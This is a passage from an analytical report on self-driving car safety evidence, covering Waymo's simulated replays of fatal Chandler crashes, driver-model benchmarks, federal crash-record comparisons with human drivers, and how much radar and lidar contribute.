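The researchers let the simulated Waymo drive at its own chosen speed, but set its starting time so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither responded. Without this adjustment, a crash could disappear even though the software hadn't reacted to anything. For example, if the original driver was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone when another car turned across the road 100 metres ahead, a Waymo starting from the same spot at 45 mph would reach the crossing point 1.5 seconds later, and the other car might already have gone.

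The simulator then generated simulated sensor data that accounted for each sensor's range, field of view, sweep and delay. Waymo's current software drove the car using this data. The other road user followed the reconstructed path and never reacted. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

The last step was to estimate injuries. For collisions between vehicles, statistical models estimate the probability that somebody is seriously hurt from the sudden change in each vehicle's speed and the direction of the force. For pedestrians and cyclists, the models use the impact speed.

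### The Chandler results

When the simulated Waymo replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes without urgent braking or steering. It stopped at red lights, waited for a large enough gap before turning left and stayed in its lane. A sober human who did the same would also have avoided these crashes, so the results provide little evidence about the benefit of the sensors.

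The responder's role is the harder test.

| Type of crash | Responder roles | Avoided | Made less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a junction | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| With a pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Struck from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

Both head-on crashes began when an oncoming vehicle moved into the responder's lane. In one, the Waymo braked and let the vehicle pass in front, and in the other it moved to the right within its lane. In the three crashes whose outcomes did not change, the Waymo behaved much as the original driver had. The struck car was waiting at a red light, pulling away from a light that had just turned green, or travelling at a steady speed.

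The four crashes that became less severe all involved somebody turning left across the Waymo's path.

| Crash | Responder's impact speed, human driver | Responder's impact speed, simulated Waymo | Risk of serious injury, original | Risk of serious injury, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (turning motorcycle) | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% | 37% |
| 2 | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% | 12% |
| 3 | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% | 0.7% |
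| 4 | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% | 13% |

These results compare the software only with the drivers who actually crashed.

### An attentive human in the same crashes

In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues made a stricter comparison by simulating the same crashes with NIEON, Waymo's model of an always-attentive human driver. The model stays within the human limits of 8.3 m/s² for braking and 6.4 m/s² for sideways acceleration. When it swerves, it steers towards a point four metres to the side and rotates the steering wheel at up to two full turns per second.

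The researchers simulated the model braking in a straight line, while swerving left, and while swerving right. They discarded any swerve that left the road or hit a fixed object. Kusano and colleagues explain that the model then has an advantage no real driver has, because it is credited with whichever manoeuvre turned out best.

Until urgent action became necessary, the human model drove exactly as the Waymo did, at the same speed and with the same early slowing. The researchers also left out the three crashes in which another vehicle struck the car from behind. In 20 of the remaining 36, the Waymo avoided the crash without urgent action, so there was no emergency response to compare. In the other 16, the Waymo prevented 12 crashes and the human model prevented 10.

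| What happened in the 39 responder roles | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo avoided the crash without urgent action | 20 |
| Waymo and the human model both avoided it with urgent action | 10 |
| Only Waymo avoided it | 2 |
| Neither avoided it | 4 |
| Struck from behind, not tried with the human model | 3 |

To compare injuries, the researchers added up the probability p of serious injury across the crashes:

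injury reduction = 1 − Σp(simulated)/Σp(original)

For the four less severe crashes in the earlier table, the original probabilities add up to 1.17 and the simulated ones to 0.63, a reduction of 46%. Across all 16 conflicts, including those avoided completely, the reduction was 93% for the Waymo and 84% for the human model. The Waymo therefore left 7% of the original risk and the human model 16%, a larger relative difference than in the collision counts.

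All six of the human model's collisions involved left turns across its path. In three, it had not begun to brake or steer before impact. The researchers attribute the Waymo's better results mainly to its earlier response.

### What the replays suggest about sensing

In just two of the 39 responder crashes, about 5%, the Waymo avoided a collision that the attentive human model did not. That model represents a driver who was already looking in the right direction, so a wider view cannot explain the difference. In the two head-on crashes, which most resemble a swerve into the car's path, the human model did as well as the Waymo.

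All-round sensing may have helped more in the 20 crashes that the Waymo avoided without urgent action. Waymo's *Replaying real life* describes a replay in which the Waymo approaches a green light, detects a speeding car on the side road and predicts that the car will run the red light. The Waymo slows down well in advance and lets the car pass. A human driver with a green light might not have looked down the side road.

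But the study cannot show how many of these 20 crashes an attentive human would have avoided, because it did not test the human model on the approach to each crash. Keeping to the speed limit may have been enough to avoid some of them. The 2021 study suggests that the original responders may have been distracted, which would explain why they had not slowed down. It also says that the reconstructions may be inaccurate or may omit traffic that blocked the drivers' view.

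The results show how much depends on what happens before the emergency. Koopman made a similar point when he told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records.

### How far to trust the studies

Waymo wrote both studies, chose which crashes to include and ran the simulations on its own software, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly. The outside engineers who reconstructed the crashes did not know the purpose of the work, which protects the reconstructions from bias, but not the later steps.

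The samples are also small. If the 39 responder roles were a random sample of such conflicts, the true share that the Waymo would avoid could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 91%. The Waymo avoided only two more crashes than the human model. If the two were equally good and chance decided those two crashes, the Waymo would still come out ahead in both one time in four. The Waymo also had a lower injury risk in all six crashes that the human model failed to avoid, which is stronger evidence of a real difference.

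Leaving out the three crashes in which the car was hit from behind raises the share that the Waymo avoided from 82% to 89%. Scanlon and colleagues report both figures and argue that no manoeuvre would have helped in those three cases. This is plausible for a car waiting at a red light, but less certain for the one that was moving steadily and might have been able to change lanes. These were the only crashes where the danger came from behind, so without them the comparison cannot test whether rear sensors give the car an advantage over a person.

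The human model inherits the Waymo's approach speed, which can bias the comparison in either direction. The model benefits from the Waymo's caution, but it also approaches too fast if the Waymo does. In one crash, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit. The Waymo drove at the limit, so the human model did too, and the model's estimated injury risk was slightly higher than in the real crash.

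The researchers chose this arrangement to isolate the emergency response, and they say the results should not be used to judge how well the Waymo avoids conflicts. The comparison therefore leaves out conflict avoidance, which is half of what regulators mean by a "careful and competent" driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such benchmarks, calls NIEON a pioneering model because it steers as well as brakes. But the survey also says a careful driver model should perceive risks in time, and with NIEON that task is left to the car being tested.

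The simulated sensors may also make the car seem to perform better than it would on a real road. Scanlon and colleagues designed theirs in 2021 to reproduce average performance, without the occasional bad reading, and say that future work should include this variation. The reconstructions also omit most of the surrounding traffic, such as a lorry in the next lane that might have blocked the view of a turning car. The road was dry in every crash for which the records gave its condition.

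The researchers had checked the simulated sensors against real recordings. In the 2022 study, they also gave every part of the software a delay longer than 95% of those measured on the road. All the parts are unlikely to be that slow at once, so the simulated car probably reacted later than a real one would. The researchers acknowledge that some of the crashes were borderline between a collision and a near miss, so a small change in speed or position could reverse the result.

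The set is also limited to crashes that humans caused. A self-driving car that avoids those drivers' mistakes can still make its own, such as driving into a flooded road, and replaying old crashes will not reveal these. The researchers acknowledge this and say that Waymo looks for such failures by other methods.

### Larger tests and newer human models

Kusano and colleagues describe a much larger test, which Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It contained more than 13,000 scenarios. Of these, 48% involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest involved a possible conflict with a vehicle. Many scenarios used real sensor data from a test track, which partly addresses the objection about simulated sensors. Waymo also repeated the whole test with simulated light fog.

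The researchers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups. In each group, the software had to do at least as well as the NIEON model of a human driver on both collisions and serious injuries. It passed, but the paper does not give the number of collisions for the software or the model, so the margin is unknown. Waymo gave the model a slower response in conflicts with vehicles than in those with pedestrians and cyclists, because people outside a vehicle are more likely to be badly hurt. This makes the vehicle part of the test easier to pass.

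To check the simulator, Waymo reproduced about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies. The simulator predicted at least as many collisions as happened on the track. The dummies represented pedestrians and cyclists because hitting a real car would endanger the test staff. The check therefore provides less evidence about conflicts between vehicles.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor to NIEON called ReD, short for Reference Driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from the size and growth of its image, as people do. It predicts several paths that the vehicle might take, at first assuming that the other driver will follow the rules. If events differ enough from the outcomes it prefers and predicts, it abandons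 its plan and searches for a better one. The model must itself choose between braking and steering, so it does not get the best of three attempts, and it includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot from one pedal to the other.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it matched human behaviour when a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming vehicle cuts across the driver's path. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third situation, in which a car pulls out from the right at a junction. According to the paper, the model closely reproduces when people respond, which manoeuvre they choose and how they carry it out.

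Waymo says that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. That would answer the objection about inherited approach speed, but the three published situations all begin with another driver's sudden move. Waymo compares the model only with people in these situations, and the announcement gives no results for its cars. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can make their own comparisons.

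*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses the SVL Simulator to test self-driving software in scenarios based on real crashes. It grades each run by how close the vehicles came to colliding, not only by whether they collided. As in the Chandler studies, the other vehicle follows a fixed path.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a method for generating crashes in which drivers form an intention, become aware of the risk and then respond, usually by slowing down. Its crashes match the timing and mix of real ones more closely than those of competing methods, but realism remains a problem for the whole approach. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) argues that it is still unclear whether simulations built from written crash reports are realistic enough to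 support a safety claim. The Chandler reconstructions used photographs and data recorders as well as written reports, but not in every case.

### The missing reversing vehicles

None of the 72 simulated Chandler crashes involved a reversing vehicle, which is unsurprising because few fatal crashes do. According to national figures in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, backing crashes make up about 1% of police-reported collisions on urban roads with limits of up to 45 mph, but less than 0.1% of fatal ones. At that rate, a set of 107 fatal crashes would include about 0.1 backing crashes on average. The three situations used to test ReD do not include reversing either.

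Waymo's larger test probably includes some vehicles that back out of parking spaces or driveways. While preparing it, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing and found that their scenarios did not cover 106 of them. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways, and Waymo added new scenarios in response. But the service area did not include car parks, where many backing crashes happen.

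The scoring would also miss a truck backing into a waiting car. The collision count leaves out any impact while the Waymo is stationary, and an impact at walking pace would rarely reach the threshold for a serious injury. The researchers say the exclusions make no difference because the car and the human model would have the same outcome, but the outcomes could differ if there is room to back away, because the car can start reversing sooner than a person can. The NIEON model, as described in 2022, could not back away at all, because its only responses are to brake and to swerve while braking.

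*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* includes the only published replay of a backing conflict. The paper covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with test drivers. Whenever a test driver took over, Waymo simulated what the software would have done if left in control. In one simulation, another vehicle backed into the side of the Waymo at less than 3 mph. The paper does not describe what the test driver did, but takeovers prevented any real contact in 27 of the 29 cases where the simulation showed contact, so the human probably did better than the software in this one.

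## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Reversing vehicles are almost absent from the simulated replays, but the federal crash files contain about 200 of them. Wiacek sorted 1,437 crashes of self-driving cars and other light vehicles that companies reported between July 2021 and June 2025. In 191 of them, another vehicle or object backed into the self-driving car, and in 10 the self-driving car backed into another vehicle. In rear-end crashes during driverless operation, other drivers hit the self-driving car 256 times, and the self-driving car hit another vehicle six times. About 60% of the crashes that happened with the automated system driving involved a stopped car.

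These counts show which vehicle hit the other, but human drivers also get hit while waiting at red lights. To find out whether self-driving cars do better, researchers have to compare how often self-driving cars and human drivers have the same kind of crash per mile.

### Waymo and human drivers, by crash type

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made this comparison for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They identified 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, many of which described the same event. They excluded incidents on private property or with a human driving, and events that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. Of the 736 crashes that remained, 429 involved a stopped self-driving car and 94 were backing crashes.

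Police records of human crashes omit most minor bumps, while companies had to report nearly all of theirs. To make the two comparable, the researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22%), including five of the six head-on crashes but only 7 of the 94 backing crashes, the lowest share of any type.

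Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the comparison with human drivers covers only Waymo's driverless cars. They had 64 crashes that may have been reportable to police in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower. The third column of the table applies the human rates to Waymo's mileage.

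| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| T-bone and angle | 23 | 59 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 39 | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Head-on | 3 | 6.7 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 1.38 |
| Other vehicle hits the car from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Car hits another vehicle from behind | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
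| Backing, whichever vehicle reverses | 1 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.05 to 2.69 |

Waymo's largest advantage was in avoiding collisions with the vehicle ahead, which its cars hardly ever hit. An attentive driver who keeps a sensible following distance would also avoid these collisions. The evidence is weaker for the crashes most relevant to this question, in which another vehicle reverses into the car, crosses the centre line or hits it from behind. For all three types, the best estimate favours Waymo, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

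### Why the backing result is so uncertain

The interval for backing crashes runs from a 95% reduction to nearly three times the human rate. The reason is that Waymo had just one. A standard approximation reproduces the limits in the table:

limits = ratio × e^(±1.96·√(1/a + 1/b))

Here a is the number of Waymo crashes and b the number of human crashes. Because b is in the thousands, 1/b is negligible and the width of the interval depends almost entirely on a. The upper and lower limits are the estimate multiplied and divided by about 7 when there is one Waymo crash, and by about 1.5 when there are 23, as there were for T-bone and angle collisions.

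Chance alone could easily have produced the backing result. At the human rate, a fleet would average 2.6 such crashes in 50 million miles, and it would have one or none about a quarter of the time. If the true ratio is 0.38, the upper limit would fall below 1 after around five crashes, or some 250 million miles. Waymo has since driven that far, so repeating the coding on newer reports might show whether the difference is real.

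The study also leaves out many collisions. Police records generally exclude car parks and driveways, where people do much of their reversing, and 87 of the 94 backing crashes were too minor to compare. Nobody has a reliable count of how often human-driven cars are bumped at traffic lights. If all-round sensing prevents many such minor collisions, a study based on police records would miss most of the benefit.

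### Injury crashes over 271 million miles

Injury crashes are easier to compare because people report more of them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles, which Waymo calls "rider-only", and divides crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark at intersections and 74% less frequent in lateral conflicts, such as when one vehicle moves into the next lane. There were no backing crashes with injuries, compared with two expected from the human benchmark. That difference is not statistically significant, because when two crashes are expected, there is about a one in seven chance of having none.

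Waymo now publishes the same comparison for 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated.

| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected | Waymo's injury crashes | Airbag crashes expected | Waymo's airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
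| Lateral | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Head-on | not listed | not listed | 13 | 9 |

The intersection figures are the best evidence in the crash records that self-driving cars avoid collisions that other people start. Other drivers start about half of an average driver's collisions with other vehicles. A fleet that never started a crash but responded no better than an average driver would therefore still have had about 200 of the 404 injury crashes, while Waymo had 15.

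The IIHS results support a weaker version of this conclusion. In that study, a fleet that started no T-bone or angle crashes would still be expected to have about 29, and Waymo had 23. The two studies may differ because of crash severity. Braking before impact can turn a crash that would have injured someone into one that only dents a door, and IIHS still counts that crash if somebody would have called the police. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes of all types combined, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

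Rear-end crashes show a quite different pattern. At the human rate, another vehicle would hit the car from behind in about half of the 169 expected injury crashes, or 85. Waymo does not report how many of its own 88 crashes were of this kind, but if its cars did the striking in about one in nine, as other data suggest, then other vehicles struck them about 78 times. That is close enough to 85 that the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction in rear-end injury crashes would then come from Waymo's cars running into other vehicles less often.

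The estimate is sensitive to Waymo's decision to raise its human benchmark because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number would be about 57 instead of 85, and Waymo's cars would appear to get hit from behind more often than cars driven by people. But people may be especially unlikely to report a stiff neck after a low-speed bump, in which case the adjustment is too small for this type of crash. Either way, the records give little sign that rear-facing sensors have prevented many injuries from rear-end collisions. This fits the earlier calculation that a stopped car has to pull away implausibly early to escape a vehicle approaching fast from behind.

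Head-on crashes are the closest match to a swerve across the centre line. Waymo had nine in which an airbag inflated, against 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant. The published list of injury crashes has no row for head-on or backing crashes. The listed types add up to about 15 fewer Waymo crashes and 35 fewer expected crashes than the totals, and the missing crashes are presumably of those two types. If so, the reduction for the two types combined was a little over half, much less than at intersections.

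Some crashes follow an earlier collision, as in Tempe, where a driver ran a red light and the resulting crash pushed two cars into Waymos. Crashes of this kind that injured someone fell by 59%, but the difference in those that inflated an airbag was not statistically significant.

### The mix of crashes across all companies

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares types of crashes rather than crash rates, so it doesn't need mileage data and can cover every company that reports to NHTSA. The study used a language model to sort the written crash narratives into federal crash types, then compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The main comparison involves 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 576 of which happened in driverless operation.

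A crash type's share of all crashes can mislead if it is read as a measure of risk. In the IIHS data, backing crashes made up 1.6% of Waymo's total and 1.3% of the human total, even though Waymo's estimated rate of backing crashes was 62% lower. Their share was higher because Waymo's overall rate of other crashes was lower by an even larger percentage.

The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers, depending on how serious a crash had to be for the study to count it. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck self-driving cars about eight times as often as self-driving cars struck them, though the true figure could be anywhere from four to twenty times. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has a vehicle in front and a vehicle behind.

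Self-driving cars were also much more likely to be stationary at the moment of impact.

| Type of crash | Self-driving car stationary | Human-driven car stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles going straight on crossing roads | 20% | 0.4% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turning into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

The first row is the most interesting, because people seldom stop in the path of crossing traffic unless something has gone wrong. Some of these self-driving cars probably detected the other vehicle, stopped and were hit anyway, as in the Las Vegas shuttle collision. Others may have stopped in a bad place because they were too cautious. The files do not separate the two. The human figures also rely partly on what drivers told the police, and those drivers may have had reason to describe their own movements in a way that avoided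 blame.

By one measure, backing crashes formed 10.3 times as large a share of the more serious driverless crashes as of human ones. This excess reflects how companies recover their cars more than how the cars handle reversing trucks. A crash counted as serious if anyone was clearly hurt, an airbag inflated or any vehicle needed towing, and companies often tow a self-driving car because a sensor has lost its calibration or because their rules forbid it to continue. In the full set of crashes, only the self-driving car was towed in 791 cases, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When the study counted only tows of the other vehicle, no driverless backing crashes remained in the serious group.

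### Caution, routes and speed

Even firm evidence that driverless cars are hit less often would not show that their sensors were the cause. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 15 metres, and the driver behind needs 35 metres to stop but has only 30. If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it takes 45 metres to stop, so the driver behind has plenty of room and the cars don't collide, even if the front car has detected nothing behind it.

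When a car keeps to the speed limit, a driver who pulls out in front of it also has more time to clear the junction. Teoh and colleagues note that the human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so their study does not show how Waymo would compare with a careful driver who has only mirrors.

Waymo's cars and human drivers also use different roads. Among the crashes that IIHS compared, 48% of Waymo's happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, although the limit was missing for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. A quieter time of day does not seem to explain the result, because 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. The mix of cities also matters little, since weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the overall reduction only from 68% to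 67%.

Estimates of the human crash rate in a city can vary widely depending on which streets they cover. For injury crashes in Phoenix, IIHS gives a human rate of 1.33 per million miles. Adjusting for the 32% of crashes that people do not report raises this to 1.96, close to Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. In San Francisco the same adjustment gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts.

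Waymo's approach better matches where its cars drive, but it makes the results depend heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes. With the lower San Francisco figure, the overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82%. Such a change would not overturn the intersection result, since 15 crashes is far below half of any plausible expected number.

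Waymo's lower crash rate could also be due to its cars being newer, since many newer cars have automatic braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the car explains little of the gap. Every Waymo in these records has cameras, radar and lidar, so its crash rate doesn't reveal how much any one sensor contributes. Camera-only fleets are more relevant to that question.

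### What the federal records leave out

Companies write their own crash narratives, which can mislead even a careful reader. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded in the data fields showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The language model in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* was told to ignore blame and consider only the point of contact, but it identified just seven of these crashes from the narratives. The study therefore used the data fields to calculate its striking ratio. Narratives also omit facts that would make a crash look more serious. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag inflated, the model classified 20 as too minor to report, based on narratives that did not mention the airbag.

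The IIHS researchers also relied on narratives, some of them partly or wholly blacked out, to judge which crashes were reportable. As a check, they looked at whether the police had been involved. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, so the judgements evidently had some basis. The researchers also counted every doubtful Waymo crash against the company, so on this point the 68% reduction is more likely to be too small than too large.

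The self-driving car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison. This is consistent with the report in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars reduce injuries without preventing collisions. In the more serious driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of cases when the self-driving car was occupied and 14% when it was empty. The figure for human drivers was 66%.

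If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, and the same pattern applied to all its injury crashes, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. Using the lower San Francisco benchmark as well would leave a reduction of slightly more than half. These are rough estimates, and occupied cars may take different routes from empty ones. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anybody is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument for front and side collisions, but a weaker one for cars hit from behind, because a rear impact often does not set off the front airbags.

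The June 2025 change in reporting rules makes it harder to track backing crashes over time. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and companies no longer have to report many bumps of this kind. A fall in reported backing crashes since then could therefore be due to the rule change alone. Waymo (2025) lists separate NHTSA files for the old and new rules in the notes to its own data. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out cars waiting in a proper parking space, even when another vehicle backs into them, because police data treat parked vehicles as fixed objects.

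Crash rates cannot be compared for other companies because their mileage data are missing. Backing crashes made up five of Cruise's 41 possibly police-reportable driverless crashes, against one of Waymo's 64. Cruise's cars may have been worse at dealing with reversing vehicles, or they may have spent more time on narrow streets with delivery trucks. Nearly 90% of Cruise's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA in April that the Standing General Order was the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. Its researchers want companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising.

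## How much of the benefit comes from radar and lidar

In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's driverless cars, all equipped with lidar and radar, crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The cars also had no human driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone. They followed detailed maps, generally kept to the speed limit and ran software that Waymo had refined for years. The 68% difference reflects the combined effect of the sensors and these other factors.

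The crash records don't show how much of the 68% reduction comes from radar and lidar. The reduction leaves 32 crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. If the same cars would have had 40 crashes with cameras alone, radar and lidar prevented eight of those 40, or a fifth. If they would have had 80, radar and lidar prevented 48, or three fifths.

### An experiment that would isolate the sensors

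A company could measure the effect of lidar by running two groups of cars on the same routes with the same software, but removing the lidar from one group. It would assign cars to the groups at random, so that differences in weather and traffic evened out. It would also have to retrain the software in the second group to work without lidar. A network that has learned to rely on lidar may do badly without it, and that result would be poor evidence of how a car designed around cameras would perform.

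Removing the lidar would not measure the value of all-round sensing, because cameras can also cover every direction. To measure that, a third group could keep every sensor but check the sides and rear only briefly, as a human driver does.

The trouble is the number of miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual statistical standard, the experiment needs enough crashes that

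ln(r) = 2.8·√(1/a + 1/b)

where r is the ratio of the two crash rates, and a and b are the numbers of crashes in the two groups. The table applies this to Waymo's record in the IIHS study, which was 64 possibly police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles, one of them a backing crash.

| Crashes counted | Miles per group to detect a doubling without lidar | Miles per group to detect a 25% increase |
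|---|---|---|
| All possibly reportable crashes | 19 million | 220 million |
| Backing crashes only | 1.2 billion | 14 billion |

The first row is feasible for a company whose cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, but the second is not. A company that believes lidar prevents injuries would also be reluctant to remove it from cars that carry passengers.

Replaying recorded conflicts would be cheaper and safer. Engineers would run a full version and a camera-only version of the software on recordings from cars with every sensor. They would note when each version first detected the other vehicle and when it had measured the vehicle's speed well enough to act, then simulate braking from those two moments. Because both versions would face identical events, the comparison would need far fewer events. The weakness is that the recorded car reacted using all its sensors, so from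 that point the simulator would have to generate what a camera-only car would have recorded.

Tesla made a real change of this kind in mid-2021, when it began moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for documents including its tests in poor visibility from before and after the switch, and any comparisons between configurations. Those documents may be the closest existing thing to the experiment, though Tesla's software presumably also changed over the same period.

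### Detection and braking with fewer sensors

An ablation study removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system performs. In a simple ablation in the Zoox study of late sensor data, ignoring the lidar reduced detection far more than ignoring the cameras. In *RAF*, adding lidar to cameras and radar greatly improved detection in bad weather.

Both results favour lidar, but neither directly measures how many collisions it would prevent. The Zoox researchers switched sensors off in a network trained with all of them, which puts cameras at a disadvantage compared with a network trained on cameras alone. Detection scores also combine near and distant objects. Cameras misjudge distance mainly at long range, so part of lidar's advantage may come from detecting vehicles that are too far away to pose an immediate collision risk.

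Darkness affects cameras more directly. Suppose dipped headlights let a camera or a person detect a pedestrian in dark clothes from 40 metres, while lidar detects her from 100 metres. The automated cars respond in 0.3 seconds and the attentive driver in one second, and all brake at 8 m/s².

| Speed | Attentive driver | Automated car, cameras only | Automated car with lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops |
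| 45 mph | Hits at 21 mph | Stops | Stops |
| 60 mph | Hits at 50 mph | Hits at 32 mph | Stops |

At 45 mph, the quick response is enough to stop the car without lidar. At 60 mph on an unlit road, only the car with lidar stops. The 40 metres is an assumption, and a camera with better low-light performance would raise the speed above which lidar is needed.

Evidence from emergency braking is more limited. Volvo's idealised simulation of the night-time crash in Tempe suggests that a forward camera and radar could have prevented it without lidar, but Volvo did not test the camera alone.

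The study of General Motors cars comes closer to an ablation on real roads. A rear camera combined with parking sensors, which measure distance directly, reduced backing crashes much more than a camera alone. Some of that gain probably came from the sensors' beep rather than their distance measurements, because a beep alerts a driver who isn't looking at the screen. That part of the gain would not carry over to a self-driving car whose computer processes every camera image.

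### What perfect sensing would leave

Most crashes by human drivers involve more than a failure to notice something. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) sorts the driver errors behind a national sample of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes into five categories. The crashes date from 2005–07 (IIHS, 2020). WRAL TechWire gives the breakdown.

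| Driver errors involved | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving only | 24% |
| Incapacitation only | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | 39% |
| Execution and performance | 23% |
| Predicting | 17% |

The last three rows overlap, since a driver can make several errors in one crash. Together they cover the 66% of crashes that could remain if automation removed only the crashes in the first two rows. Incapacitation includes alcohol, drugs, sleep and medical emergencies, according to TTNews, and sensing errors include distraction, impaired visibility and spotting a hazard too late.

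Sensors cannot prevent the remaining crashes because the driver may have seen everything. A driver doing 50 mph in a 30 mph zone can have a perfect view of a car pulling out 40 metres ahead but still be unable to stop in time. With a one-second response time and hard braking, stopping takes 54 metres at 50 mph and 25 metres at 30 mph. Speeding was a factor in 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%.

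Jessica Cicchino, who co-wrote the study, said in IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that identifying hazards better than people "would not prevent the bulk of crashes". An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected that self-driving cars would also obey the law. Fudzilla reports the group's figure for avoidable crashes as 72%, the sum of IIHS's original 34%, 23% for speeding and 15% for illegal manoeuvres. The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested, because IIHS's estimate of about a third applied to cars that drive too much like people, and Waymo's later record suggests that its cars don't drive that way.

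Neither figure measures the value of radar and lidar. The 24% covers every failure to perceive, and an always-attentive computer with ordinary cameras would prevent many of those crashes. Some crashes in the remaining 66% combined speeding with inattention, and earlier detection might have prevented a few of them. The categories also describe errors by drivers who helped cause a crash, but a driver whose car is hit by a reversing vehicle may have made none. Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues argue in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment* that it is unclear whether self-driving cars can avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

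### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla is the main company trying to make self-driving cars work without radar and lidar. It argues that cameras are cheap, that people drive by sight, and that extra sensors can give conflicting readings.

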